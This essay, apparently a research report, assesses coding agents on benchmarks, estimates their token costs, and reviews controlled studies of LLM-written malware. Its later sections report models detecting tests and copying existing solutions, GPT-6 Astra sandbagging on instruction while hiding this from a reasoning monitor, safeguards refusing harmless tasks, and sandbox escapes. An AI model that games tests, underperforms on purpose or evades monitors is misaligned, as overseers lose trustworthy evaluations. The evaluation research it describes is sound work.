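Results from Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* suggest that users cannot yet take the correctness of agents' code for granted. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) had said they could, calling correctness "table stakes" when Cognition launched the first FrontierCode in June. Senior SWE-Bench has 100 tasks from 12 open-source projects, with instructions that read like a message from a colleague. In one task, the agent gets a 549-character description of a database problem's symptoms and must find the cause. A solution is a "basic" solve if it passes every test of behaviour. A "tasteful" solve must also avoid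 unnecessary code, follow the project's conventions and compare reasonably well with an expert's solution.

Opus 5.5 leads the current ranking, with 61.8% basic solves and 39.3% tasteful ones. GPT-6 Astra has 60% and 36.8%. Even Opus 5.5 fails to produce correct behaviour in more than a third of cases, and more than a third of its correct solutions fall short on quality.

The size of the gap depends on how Snorkel AI measures it. Two language models judge the quality of the code. Snorkel AI calibrated them against human reviewers, but both are older than the top-ranked models. In early July, *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reported a tasteful rate of 15.9% for GPT-5.5. Three weeks later, after changes to the judges, the tasks and the number of attempts, the model's tasteful rate was 29.5%, while its basic rate had fallen slightly. The basic rate is probably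 more dependable.

*Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) also reports that three models tied for first in the revised results. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 each solved 33 of 95 tasks tastefully. All three succeeded on only 13 of the same tasks, and at least one succeeded on 55. Someone who ran all three and always chose the right answer would therefore do much better than any single model. But choosing requires a reliable check, and for code quality that still largely means an experienced programmer or a model that imitates one.

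### Code that gets worse as it grows

Code quality matters more when an agent has to build on its own work. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 36 problems divided into 196 stages. Each problem has three to eight stages. The agent writes a small program from scratch in the first stage, then extends it to meet a new requirement in each later one. One problem begins with a tool for searching Python files and later adds other programming languages, so an agent that ties its first version too closely to Python must redo much of it. The agent never sees the tests, and it keeps only its code from one stage to the next.

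None of the 15 models completed a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of stages. Its score rises to 28.1% if tests from earlier stages are excluded, so that an earlier mistake doesn't count against a later stage.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured how the code changed. They weighted each function by its cyclomatic complexity (roughly, the number of separate paths through it) times the square root of its length in lines. "Erosion" is the share of the total weight in functions with a complexity above 10. High erosion means that much of the program's logic is in a few functions that are hard to change safely. Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 20, and ten functions of 25 lines with a complexity of 4. The large function weighs 20 × 10 = 200, and the small ones weigh 4 × 5 = 20 each, or 200 together, so erosion is 50%.

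Erosion increased during 77% of the agents' attempts. In one program by Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages because the model kept adding near-identical branches to it. Erosion averaged 68% in the agents' code and 34% in 473 human-written Python projects. The agents' code was also more than twice as verbose as the human code, measured by the share of lines that were duplicated or long-winded.

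Erosion grew about five times faster per stage in the agents' code than per sampled change in the human projects. That comparison is a little unfair, since each stage adds a whole feature and a human change may be tiny. This mismatch is less able to explain the difference in overall erosion levels.

It is less clear that messy code caused the failures. When Orlanski and colleagues instructed GPT-5.5 to avoid typical bad habits, erosion fell from 49% to 21%, but the share of stages passing every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Cleaner code did not make the agent more accurate over a handful of stages, though messy code may do its damage later. That damage would matter little to someone who uses a program once and abandons it, but more to anyone who keeps extending one, whether ordinary or malicious.

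Newer models have raised the best score only modestly. Snorkel AI lists GPT-5.6 Sol first with 32.1% on the more lenient measure, four points above GPT-5.5, and Opus 5.5 at 29.6%, up from 20.9% for Opus 4.7. Scores on ProgramBench, where the agent can consult a finished program, have risen far more since May. The two benchmarks differ in too many ways to attribute the whole difference to access to a finished program, but it fits the idea that agents improve fastest where they can check their own work.

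### Has the human work moved, or is it shrinking?

Paul Dix, the founder of the database company InfluxDB, responded to the Bun rewrite with an essay called *The end of programming*. 凤凰网 summarises Dix as arguing that nobody can read a million lines of new code, so developers now write instructions, build harnesses and tests, and let agents run until the results are right. On this view, human work has moved to specifying and checking. Carlini's experience fits this view well, as does a talk by Brian Yang of OpenAI reported in InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026). Yang's team built ChatGPT's advertising product with no human-written code, but relied on layers of testing and reviewed pull requests in batches. Yang described the engineers as managers of agents.

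But agents are taking over some of the checking. In a post that Piirainen quotes, Sumner wrote that most of Bun's pull requests now "come from Claude prompting Claude". Six months earlier, most had come from people prompting Claude. In one summer month, Bun's automated account made about 15,800 changes and Sumner made 790. In Senior SWE-Bench, an agent writes new tests to suit each submitted feature. In one of Cognition's automated reviews, an agent found a security hole in code that a project's human maintainers had accepted.

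In most of these cases, though, the agents had an existing standard for the right answer. Bun had its old test suite. The test-writing agent in Senior SWE-Bench follows an expert's instructions, and Snorkel AI rejects a task unless the agent's tests accept the expert's solution all three times. Wang and colleagues found that agents do much worse when they write tests from a specification alone.

People do far less work per line of code than they used to, but the work of deciding what counts as correct has shrunk least. For now, how large a program agents can write unattended depends mainly on how well its correctness can be checked automatically. Agents can produce hundreds of thousands of lines when they have a thorough checker, but otherwise somebody has to keep correcting them, as the engineer behind DrawSolve did.

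More capable models may loosen this limit by inferring better what people want, and rising scores on Senior SWE-Bench's short instructions suggest that this is starting to happen. They also make checkers harder to build, because they are better at detecting that they are being tested. Ehrenberg found signs of such detection in 49% of Fable 5's attempts, compared with 16.7% of Opus 4.8's, often alongside a search for an existing solution to copy. Snorkel AI responded by limiting internet access to a short list of approved sites. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard*, which includes an independent run of FrontierCode 2.0, gives a score of zero to any attempt that used forbidden solution material. An agent working on a real project can take similar shortcuts, and whoever builds the checker has to anticipate them.

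## How are the time and token costs estimated?

Rebuilding gotree cost $251 and writing the C compiler cost nearly $20,000, but these figures cover only the tokens used in two successful projects. An estimate of the expected cost must also include failed attempts and the work of checking results. Judging whether the total is cheap also requires a rough estimate of what human programmers would have cost. All the calculations below are based on ordinary software.

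### The token bill

Input and output tokens have separate prices:

cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

Many providers also cache recently read text to avoid processing it again, and they charge much less for cached input. Cached input therefore needs its own term in the formula. Some providers, including Anthropic, also charge for writing text to the cache.

Input tokens account for most of an agent's cost because the scaffold resends the whole conversation at every step. Suppose an agent begins with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each of 50 steps adds 1,000 tokens, half of them written by the model. The model writes 25,000 tokens in total but reads about 1.7 million. At $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the input costs $8.63 and the output $0.63. Doubling the number of steps doubles the output but more than triples the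 input.

If cached input costs a tenth of the normal price and storing it costs nothing extra, caching cuts the bill from about $9.25 to $1.75. Rereading old text is still the largest item, at $0.83.

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in real work. Agents running on eight models attempted 500 repairs to open-source projects, four times each. On average, a repair used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single-answer reasoning question about code. In a closer analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5, cached input was the largest cost in every phase of the work, even though each output token cost dozens of times more. *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* (Kan, Nanos and Kruse, 2026) gives preliminary input-to-output ratios of 80 to 1 for Codex and 100 to 1 for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

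An agent's cost is easy to calculate afterwards but hard to predict. In Bai's experiments, the most expensive of an agent's four attempts at a problem typically cost twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one attempt used 30 times as many tokens as another. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest attempt to the next cheapest and then levelled off. In the expensive attempts, agents more often went back to view and edit the same files.

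Human judgements of difficulty don't predict token use well. About 7% of the repairs that experts expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average repair expected to take over an hour. The models were also poor at forecasting their own token use. Their predictions had a correlation of at most 0.39 with the actual numbers, and every model tended to guess too low. Two of the older models used more than twice as many tokens on the forecast as on the repair. These were small repairs by models that are now old, and forecasts for whole programs may be better or worse.

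### The compiler's bill

Carlini reports that the compiler project consumed 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens, for just under $20,000. The result was about 100,000 lines of code, so each line in the final program took:

- 20,000 input tokens
- 1,400 output tokens
- $0.20

A line of code is about ten tokens long, so the agents wrote roughly 140 tokens for every one that ended up in the compiler. The rest included reasoning, commands, tests, notes and code they later replaced. An estimate based only on the finished code would therefore be far too low. At $25 per million tokens, it would put the cost of a million tokens of finished code at $25.

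List prices at the time account for only $13,500 of the total. At $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the input would cost $10,000 and the output $3,500. The reason for the remaining $6,500 is not clear from the published figures. If the 2 billion input tokens included cached ones, a discount for those would widen the gap.

The 2 billion figure may leave out cached input. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the list price, $6,500 would pay for 13 billion of them. Total input would then be 15 billion tokens, or about 107 for every output token, which is close to the ratio Kan and colleagues give for Claude Code. Each final line would have taken about 150,000 input tokens rather than 20,000. This is a guess, and charges for storing text in the cache or for faster service could also explain some of the difference.

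The $0.20 per line is an average for one project, so multiplying it by another program's length is risky. Few programs come with such good tests, and the compiler's later lines probably cost more than its early ones, as regressions became more frequent. The Bun rewrite cost a similar amount, about $0.17 per line, based on a 凤凰网 headline that reported an AI bill of $165,000 for a million lines. However, Bun also started with a good test suite.

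### Paying for the failures

Someone who wants a working program may need several attempts and has to check each one. If every attempt has the same chance of success, the average number of attempts needed is one divided by that chance. A 25% success rate means four attempts on average. This gives:

expected cost per success = (cost of a run + cost of checking it) / success rate

For example, if each attempt cost $251, as in gotree's run, plus an invented $400 to check, and an invented 25% of attempts succeeded, the expected cost per success would be ($251 + $400) / 0.25 = $2,604. This is more than ten times the cost of the single run, and checking accounts for $1,600 of it.

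This is an average, and an unlucky user could pay much more. With a 25% success rate, the first four attempts all fail 32% of the time. A user who wanted a 95% chance of at least one success would need to budget for 11 attempts, or $7,161.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so four failures don't change the estimated chance that the fifth attempt succeeds. This assumption is often false. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its average success rate was near 50%, but paying for more attempts would have wasted money on the tasks it always failed.

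The formula also assumes a reliable check. A check that accepts failed programs makes a project look cheaper because the user sometimes stops paying before the program works. If the check in the gotree example wrongly accepted one in ten failed programs, the user would spend about $2,003 on average before accepting a program, but 23% of the accepted programs would be wrong.

The cost of a run should be averaged over all attempts, including failures, which tend to be more expensive. Bai and colleagues tested eight models, which all solved 230 of the problems and all failed on 100 others. The models generally used more tokens on the problems they failed. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 but about two million for Kimi K2. Bai and colleagues suggest that models can't reliably recognise a hopeless task, so they keep rereading and retrying.

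Published costs often come from successful runs. Clark quotes $100 to $400 for successful rebuilds of gotree by Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in several programming languages. That range is more informative than $251 alone, but it excludes the cost of unsuccessful attempts. Carlini's $20,000 similarly covers the work by Opus 4.6 but not his attempts with earlier models.

### Hours and days

Epoch AI estimates that gotree would take 2 to 17 weeks of human work, or 80 to 680 hours at 40 hours a week. Opus 4.7 took 14 hours, so it was about 6 to 49 times as fast. The range is wide because nobody timed an engineer doing the job.

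In another MirrorCode run, a model worked for 19 days without human help, at a cost of $2,600, on a program that Epoch AI describes as one of the benchmark's largest. If the program was in the Large group, where no model solved anything, the run did not produce a perfect copy.

The 19-day run cost about $5.70 an hour and the gotree run about $18 an hour. Such differences arise partly because agents spend time waiting for commands to finish, which uses no tokens. Time and token cost therefore need separate estimates.

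The compiler project's sixteen agents took two weeks to produce 140 million tokens. At 50 tokens a second, a plausible speed for a commercial model, writing that many tokens would take one agent 32 days, or sixteen agents two days. If the agents ran throughout, they must have spent most of the two weeks reading input, compiling code and running tests. A faster model would speed up only part of this work. It can also be expensive, since Kan and colleagues describe a fast mode that runs about 2.5 times as fast for six times the price.

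### METR's time horizon

Most claims about how much work an agent has saved depend on an estimate of how long people would take to do it. The best-known measure based on human task times is METR's time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model would complete half the time. It does not measure how long the model can work. A model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in 20 minutes, or fail at it after five hours.

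METR estimates the human time for most of its tasks by paying skilled professionals to attempt them. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, a kind of average that gives less weight to very slow ones. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve of the general form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^k)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, H is the model's time horizon and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the model has a 50% chance of success. A model with a 40-hour horizon and k = 1 would succeed at 80% of 10-hour tasks and 20% of 160-hour tasks. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is more relevant to someone who needs the work to succeed.

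*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the horizon measure. It estimated the best models' horizon at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By March 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours and warns against taking the 12-hour estimate literally. The tests had too few long tasks to distinguish between the strongest models, and in May METR marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

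METR published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. METR's new tests include much longer tasks, but most of their human completion times are estimates.

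The older Opus 4.7 did well on gotree, which Epoch AI estimates would take a person at least two weeks. This is consistent with METR's results. METR does not count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could work on them at once, and gotree's commands are also partly separate jobs. A long program made of separable parts can therefore be easier for an agent than its total human time suggests.

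Even measured human times can produce inaccurate time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the horizons rise by 28% to 47% if the analysis includes failed human attempts as well as successful ones. If the human times were all too high or all too low by the typical difference in speed between people, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the growth rate is more reliable than the number of hours for any one model.

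METR thinks its human times are probably too long for someone who knows the project well, because its contractors start with little background. Its tasks are also tidier than most real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-based estimates with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios don't mean much, because Naam compares different kinds of work and derives the METR-style figures from another index of model ability. But someone who reads "a working week" as a week of any employee's work will overestimate what agents can do.

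Time horizons are also hard to convert into one another by simple multiplication. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Other researchers have applied the same method to security tasks. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested models with help from ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a 50% horizon of about three expert hours for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, with a limit of two million tokens per task. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a similar test in which models find and exploit weaknesses in target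 systems, but it estimates expert times instead of measuring them. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February finding that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated the doubling time at eight months.

The tasks behind these horizons are mostly about finding and using weaknesses, and their limits of 2 to 2.5 million tokens are about a thousandth of what the compiler project used. The horizons therefore don't estimate how long a model would take to write a large program. The limits also affect the results, because a model that runs out of tokens fails even if it was making progress.

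### Counting lines

An older way to estimate human effort starts from the length of the program. The best-known formula is COCOMO, the Constructive Cost Model, which the software engineer Barry Boehm published in 1981 and fitted to 63 projects. Its simplest version, for a small team doing familiar work, is:

person-months = 2.4 × (thousands of lines)^1.05

The exponent is slightly above one, so effort grows a little faster than program length. For gotree's 16,000 lines, the formula gives about 44 person-months, or about 6,700 hours at Boehm's 152 working hours per month. Epoch AI estimates 80 to 680 hours for the same program. The model took 14 hours, so it could be about 6 times or nearly 480 times as fast as a person, depending on the baseline.

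The two baselines cover different jobs. Epoch AI's estimate assumes an engineer who is copying a finished program and has its documentation and tests, while COCOMO covers projects in which people also had to design the program. COCOMO dates from 1981, when programmers had much weaker tools. It has categories for harder projects, which use larger constants, and putting the same compiler in one of them would raise its estimate from about 300 person-months to as many as 900.

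A simpler method multiplies the number of lines by a typical cost per line. *What Does $33 of AI Code Generation Buy You?*, a post on a personal blog, uses a published rate of 50 to 125 lines a day and a programmer cost of $800 a day, or $6.40 to $16 a line. The post's author also claims to have written 500 to 1,000 lines a day, which would cost $0.80 to $1.60 a line. Across both estimates, a programmer costs 4 to 80 times as much per line as the compiler's $0.20.

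Both methods assume that each line of code takes significant work. When people write the code, each line usually reflects some design, testing and discussion, but an agent can produce extra lines with almost no extra work. If it copies a function ten times instead of reusing it, COCOMO's estimate of the human effort goes up, although the program does no more. The estimate can also be too low, as with the short programs that models wrote in ProgramBench.

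*The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic's code output per engineer had grown about eightfold, but that the company called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of productivity. Development schedules, including the 30-week plan for the VoidLink malware, are also unreliable baselines, because they record what a person or model expected and software schedules are often wrong.

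### Changing prices and unpaid work

A cost figure from early 2026 may already be out of date, but newer models are not always cheaper. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Opus 4.1 on the same MirrorCode tasks, while GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5. The price per token is a poor guide to total cost because models also differ in how many tokens they need. Kan and colleagues note that Anthropic's Mythos cost five times as much per token as Opus, but it used fewer tokens to solve the same problems, which offset much of the difference. Opus 4.7 also divides text into tokens differently from Opus 4.6, which can raise the token count for the same text by up to 35%.

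Comparing the cost of a completed task is better, but that cost also depends on the budget. Epoch AI says many coding benchmarks allow only about $1 to $10 per task. A model may fail under that limit but succeed with $250, so its results on such a benchmark can't be used to estimate the cost of a large program.

The largest missing cost is often the human work that supports the agents. Carlini's $20,000 does not include the time he spent on the tests and the scaffold. At the $800 a day used in the blog post, 25 days of work would double the cost. Someone else could reuse parts of his scaffold but would probably have to build new tests for a different program.

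Lichtenberg reports that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, claimed the Bun rewrite took six days and would have taken a human team about a year. The six-day figure conflicts with the 11 days reported elsewhere and leaves out the months of repairs before the release. The one-year figure is a guess by people who work for the company selling the model. Lichtenberg also points out that Sumner knew Bun better than anyone else. A user without that knowledge might pay the same price for tokens and still not get a working program.

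## What do controlled tests of malicious code generation show?

The compiler, the Bun rewrite and the cost estimates concern ordinary software. Several teams have asked models to write malicious code in controlled tests, with isolated computers and a fixed measure of success. The programs in these tests are far smaller than the compiler or Bun, and most of the models are far weaker than today's best.

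*AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* (Pianese, Orbinato and colleagues, 2026) compared scripts from four models with real malware written in PowerShell, a scripting language that comes with Windows. *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (Hortea, Romano and colleagues, 2026) tested models small enough that malware might one day carry its own copy. *The Future of Malware is LLM-powered* (2025), by the security company Netskope, reports how often short scripts written by OpenAI's models worked. In an older experiment, *LLMalMorph* (2025), a model altered existing malware and an expert repaired the results.

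| Study | Models | Program size | What counted as working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pianese and colleagues, June 2026 | Four open models, 7 to 9 billion parameters | Single commands, and scripts of up to about 250 lines | Parses, and behaves like the real sample |
| Hortea and colleagues, October 2026 | Seven open models, 20 million to 1.5 billion parameters | Two small programs, each in Python and Lua | Passes checks of grammar, requirements and execution |
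| Netskope, November 2025 | GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, with a brief test of GPT-5 | One short Python script | Runs without crashing and gives the right answer |
| *LLMalMorph*, July 2025 | One open model, 22 billion parameters | Changes to single functions in ten programs of 230 to about 8,000 lines | Compiles after human repair |

The C compiler that Carlini's agents wrote is about 400 times as long as the longest PowerShell script. LLMalMorph used larger programs, but people had already written them.

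These limits mostly reflect the researchers' circumstances. Pianese and colleagues capped script length to suit attackers with modest hardware, and left out large modular toolkits. They chose open models partly so others could repeat the work, and partly because commercial providers forbid malicious use of their models, even for research. An academic team that follows those rules can't easily test the strongest models.

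### Behaving like real malware

Pianese and colleagues collected 817 malicious scripts and 1,127 one-line commands, and paired each with an English description. They trained the four models on most of this collection, because the standard versions were not accurate enough in PowerShell, and kept 236 samples for testing. Their sampling rule implies that about 113 of those were single commands. The results combine commands and scripts, so they don't show how well the models did on the longer programs alone.

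PowerShell could parse 93.4% of the scripts written by a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, compared with 78.8% to 86.8% for the other three models. Most of the parsing errors came from scripts that broke off before the end. A Microsoft tool that checks code against good practice flagged nothing in 44.0% of DeepSeek's scripts and 38.9% of the real malware, so the generated code was about as tidy as the code it imitated.

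To compare behaviour, the researchers ran each generated script and its real counterpart on identical virtual machines (simulated computers) and recorded which of 198 detection rules each one triggered. Security analysts write such rules to recognise suspicious actions. The overlap score is the number of rules that both scripts triggered divided by the number that at least one triggered. If the real script triggers six rules, and the generated one triggers five of those and no others, the score is 5/6, or 83%.

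DeepSeek's median overlap was 84.5%, and 48.4% of its samples triggered exactly the same rules as the originals. For the other models, the share of exact matches ranged from 30.8% to 46.6%. Many generated scripts looked quite different from the originals but behaved similarly, so comparing only the text would have underestimated the models.

The overlap score is an imperfect measure of whether a script works, because a rule can fire when a script starts a suspicious action, even if the action then fails. A single command may also trigger only one or two rules, which makes an exact match easier. The researchers also made it easier for scripts to run by switching off security features, installing the tools that some scripts needed, and simulating a network that answered any request. This was a reasonable way to isolate the models' coding ability, but it did not test the last of the five levels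 of "working", which is running in the place where the program will be used.

Remembering scripts from their original training may also have helped the models. Pianese and colleagues consider this risk negligible because, in their view, removing the disguises from the malware and writing new descriptions made the data unlike anything in that training. But their tools had flagged only about a quarter of the scripts as disguised. Much of the rest was already readable in public collections, so the models may have seen it in training.

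### How small a model can be

Hortea and colleagues studied how small a model can be and still write malicious code, since malware that carried its own model would not need to contact a commercial service. They asked models to write two programs, one to list the contents of folders and another to create a backdoor, which is a hidden way into a computer.

Their main score is the chance that at least one of five attempts works. This is generous, because a model that succeeds on 37% of single attempts will succeed at least once in five about 90% of the time. As with repeated runs of MirrorCode, someone also needs a reliable way to identify the attempt that worked.

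Models with fewer than 300 million parameters almost never succeeded, and those with 360 and 500 million succeeded only occasionally. The largest model, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, scored between 99.2% and 100% on both tasks in both languages under its best conditions. Hortea and colleagues therefore describe a sharp improvement between one and two billion parameters.

The evidence for that improvement comes from one model. The 500-million-parameter version belongs to the same family, so size probably explains much of the difference between the two, but another family might improve at a different size.

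The researchers conclude that such models are insufficient for writing sophisticated malware on their own, despite near-perfect scores on these tasks. The scores are compatible with that conclusion because the tasks are tiny and the top scores come from the best of many test conditions. Small models mostly made grammar errors or missed a requirement, while more of the largest model's failures appeared only when the program ran. Letting models see their errors and try again up to ten times helped the largest model but did little for the others.

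### A result that dated quickly

Netskope's scripts had a simple job, which was to report whether they were running on a virtual machine or a physical computer. The company ran 20 trials in each of three environments:

| Environment | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine on a workstation | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Virtual desktop hosted by Amazon | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Physical computer | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

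The high scores on the physical computer are weak evidence that the scripts worked, because a script that always returned "physical" would pass every trial there and fail all the others. The results on Amazon's desktop come close to that pattern. Netskope concluded that this code was too unreliable for malware to depend on, a fair conclusion about those two models.

But in a preliminary test on Amazon's desktop, GPT-5 passed 18 of 20 trials. With so few trials, the true pass rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. Netskope gives no GPT-5 result for a physical computer, and a script that always answered "virtual" would have passed all 20 trials on the desktop. Still, a rise from 3 to 18 is too large to be luck. Netskope said the reliability problem was shrinking rapidly, and GPT-5 is now well behind the best models.

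### The work that people did

The researchers wrote much of the specification themselves. In the PowerShell study, the descriptions list steps, each corresponding to one or a few lines of code. The average description is 105 tokens long, for 396 tokens of code. At that ratio, the 100,000-line C compiler would have needed a description of about 200,000 words, whereas Carlini's specification was short. The PowerShell models had to translate a design into code, so the test shows little about whether they could have produced the design.

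When Hortea and colleagues spelled out the algorithm for the folder-listing program, the largest model's score in Lua rose from 30.0% to 91.1%. In Python, which has far more public code to learn from, it rose from 72.2% to 99.8%. The same detail made the smaller models perform worse. So the 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded partly because people broke the task down for it.

LLMalMorph is the only one of the four studies that timed human debugging. Its results are outdated because the model dates from 2024, but they show what an expert had to fix. The model invented functions, made syntax errors, misused unfamiliar libraries, and sometimes left a placeholder instead of code. One of the researchers, an expert in this kind of malware, spent 13.67 hours repairing 618 altered versions, or about 1.3 minutes each.

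The 1.3-minute figure is so low for two reasons. Each version added one changed function to code that the expert had already repaired, so there was usually only one new place to look. The expert also stopped as soon as the program compiled, and deliberately left faults in its logic alone. For three of the ten programs, fewer than half of the versions the researchers checked still did what the original did. The 1.3 minutes therefore covers only the time needed to get a program to compile, and making it work again could have taken much longer.

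The researchers argue that to make the same repairs, an attacker would need "only" C or C++, some knowledge of Windows and familiarity with a few libraries, which is still a fair amount of programming skill. Because the original programs already worked, the model never had to decide how the parts should fit together.

### From scripts to large programs

These success rates are not a sound basis for predicting whether a model can write a large program. If a program had 20 independent parts and a model got each one right 48.4% of the time, the best exact-match rate in the PowerShell study, it would get all 20 right about once in two million attempts. Yet agents have written ordinary programs of 100,000 lines. Those agents had stronger models and could run their code, see what failed and repair it, while the PowerShell models wrote each script once, with no chance to correct it.

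Even a model that wrote every 250-line script perfectly might fail to keep a large program consistent. Cuadron and Gupta's agents handled nearly all single requests but failed most long chains of requests.

The better evidence about size still comes from ordinary software, and it is unclear how far it applies to malicious code. Like other new software, a large malicious program is likely to consist mostly of familiar parts, and there is no obvious reason why a model would write these less well because of the program's purpose. But the model may not be able to check its work in the same way, because a malicious program written from a description would come with no oracle or ready-made tests. The four studies do not test the effect of this difference, because their programs are too short for it to matter much.

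### Refusal and inability

A model can also fail a test of malicious coding because it declines to write what was requested. When Netskope asked GPT-5 for a different malicious script, the model wrote a safer script that did something else instead of refusing. A test that only checks whether the requested program works would count this the same as a failed attempt to write it.

A biology test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks published with the model, shows how much a score can depend on how refusals are counted. Astra answered 38 of the 60 multiple-choice questions correctly, a score of 63.3%. OpenAI also gives a score of 90.0%, which counts every refusal or deliberately limited answer as correct and so adds 16 questions.

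The 90.0% is an upper bound, because Astra might have got some of those 16 questions wrong. SecureBio, an outside group that tested the same model, excludes refused questions, which would give 38 out of 44, or 86%, on OpenAI's test. All three figures describe the same answers, but a reader who saw only the lowest would greatly underestimate what the model knows.

Another way to separate refusal from inability is to test a version of the model that hasn't learned to refuse. OpenAI does this for some of its biology tests, using what it calls a "helpful-only" model. Anthropic's products allow a similar comparison. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos.

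The safeguards can lower scores even on harmless work. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports a 5.1-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. The models have identical weights, and paddo attributes the gap to cyber safeguards that reacted to tasks with no cyber content. Fable 5 had the same problem on ProgramBench, where its safeguards passed requests to a weaker model. The public version's score could fall much further below its real ability on requests for malicious code, which the safeguards are meant to act on.

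A model may also do badly on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When Astra was also told to hide what it was doing, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably. Astra was following instructions, and the result is not evidence that any model has deliberately underperformed on a cyber test, but it weakens the case for treating a low score as proof of inability.

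Refusal probably explains little of the failure in the PowerShell study, since most of the unparseable scripts had broken off early. Refusal matters far more for commercial models. OpenAI says it trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably, so a low score from the public version would partly reflect that training. The score would be a fair guide to what an ordinary user can get from the model, but not to what it, or an equally capable model, could do without working safeguards.

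### What developers test instead

The developers' own cyber tests use the strongest models and much harder tasks. In most of them, the model must find flaws in software or write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. In the Astra card, ExploitGym contains 869 known flaws, and the model has to turn each one into a working attack on a test system. Sandbox Bench has 22 challenges based on software similar to some in OpenAI's internal systems, mostly programs that read particular file formats. Astra solved 10 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one.

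Some of the tests cover other skills. SRE-Bench measures reverse engineering, or working out what a finished program does without its source code. Given four attempts at each of 262 challenges, Astra solved 99.2% and Sol 68.7%. The security company Irregular also ran ten longer attack scenarios. Astra completed nine of them at least once, with an average success rate of 59%.

In the test most relevant to unattended work, OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and asked it to find and exploit unknown flaws, using up to 64 helper agents. Human experts watched for safety and checked the results but could not offer ideas. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official release, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack.

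Agents can therefore write and debug difficult attack code for more than a day with no technical help. This is strong evidence of persistence and skill, but weaker evidence that they can write large programs. Exploit code can be short, because much of the difficulty lies in finding the flaw and getting past the protections around it. OpenAI withheld the technical details because the flaws may still be unpatched, so the length of Astra's code is unknown.

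Anthropic's published tests have a similar focus. In its June card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model was far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in evaluations of "skills like exploit development". The September card for Mythos 5.1 names four tests, two of which, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, also appear in OpenAI's card. The other two, OSS-Fuzz and Firefox 147, are named after a project that searches open-source software for flaws and a version of the Firefox browser. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports further progress in finding flaws with Mythos 5.2, released in November. The UK AI Security Institute's time-horizon tasks are also about finding and exploiting weaknesses.

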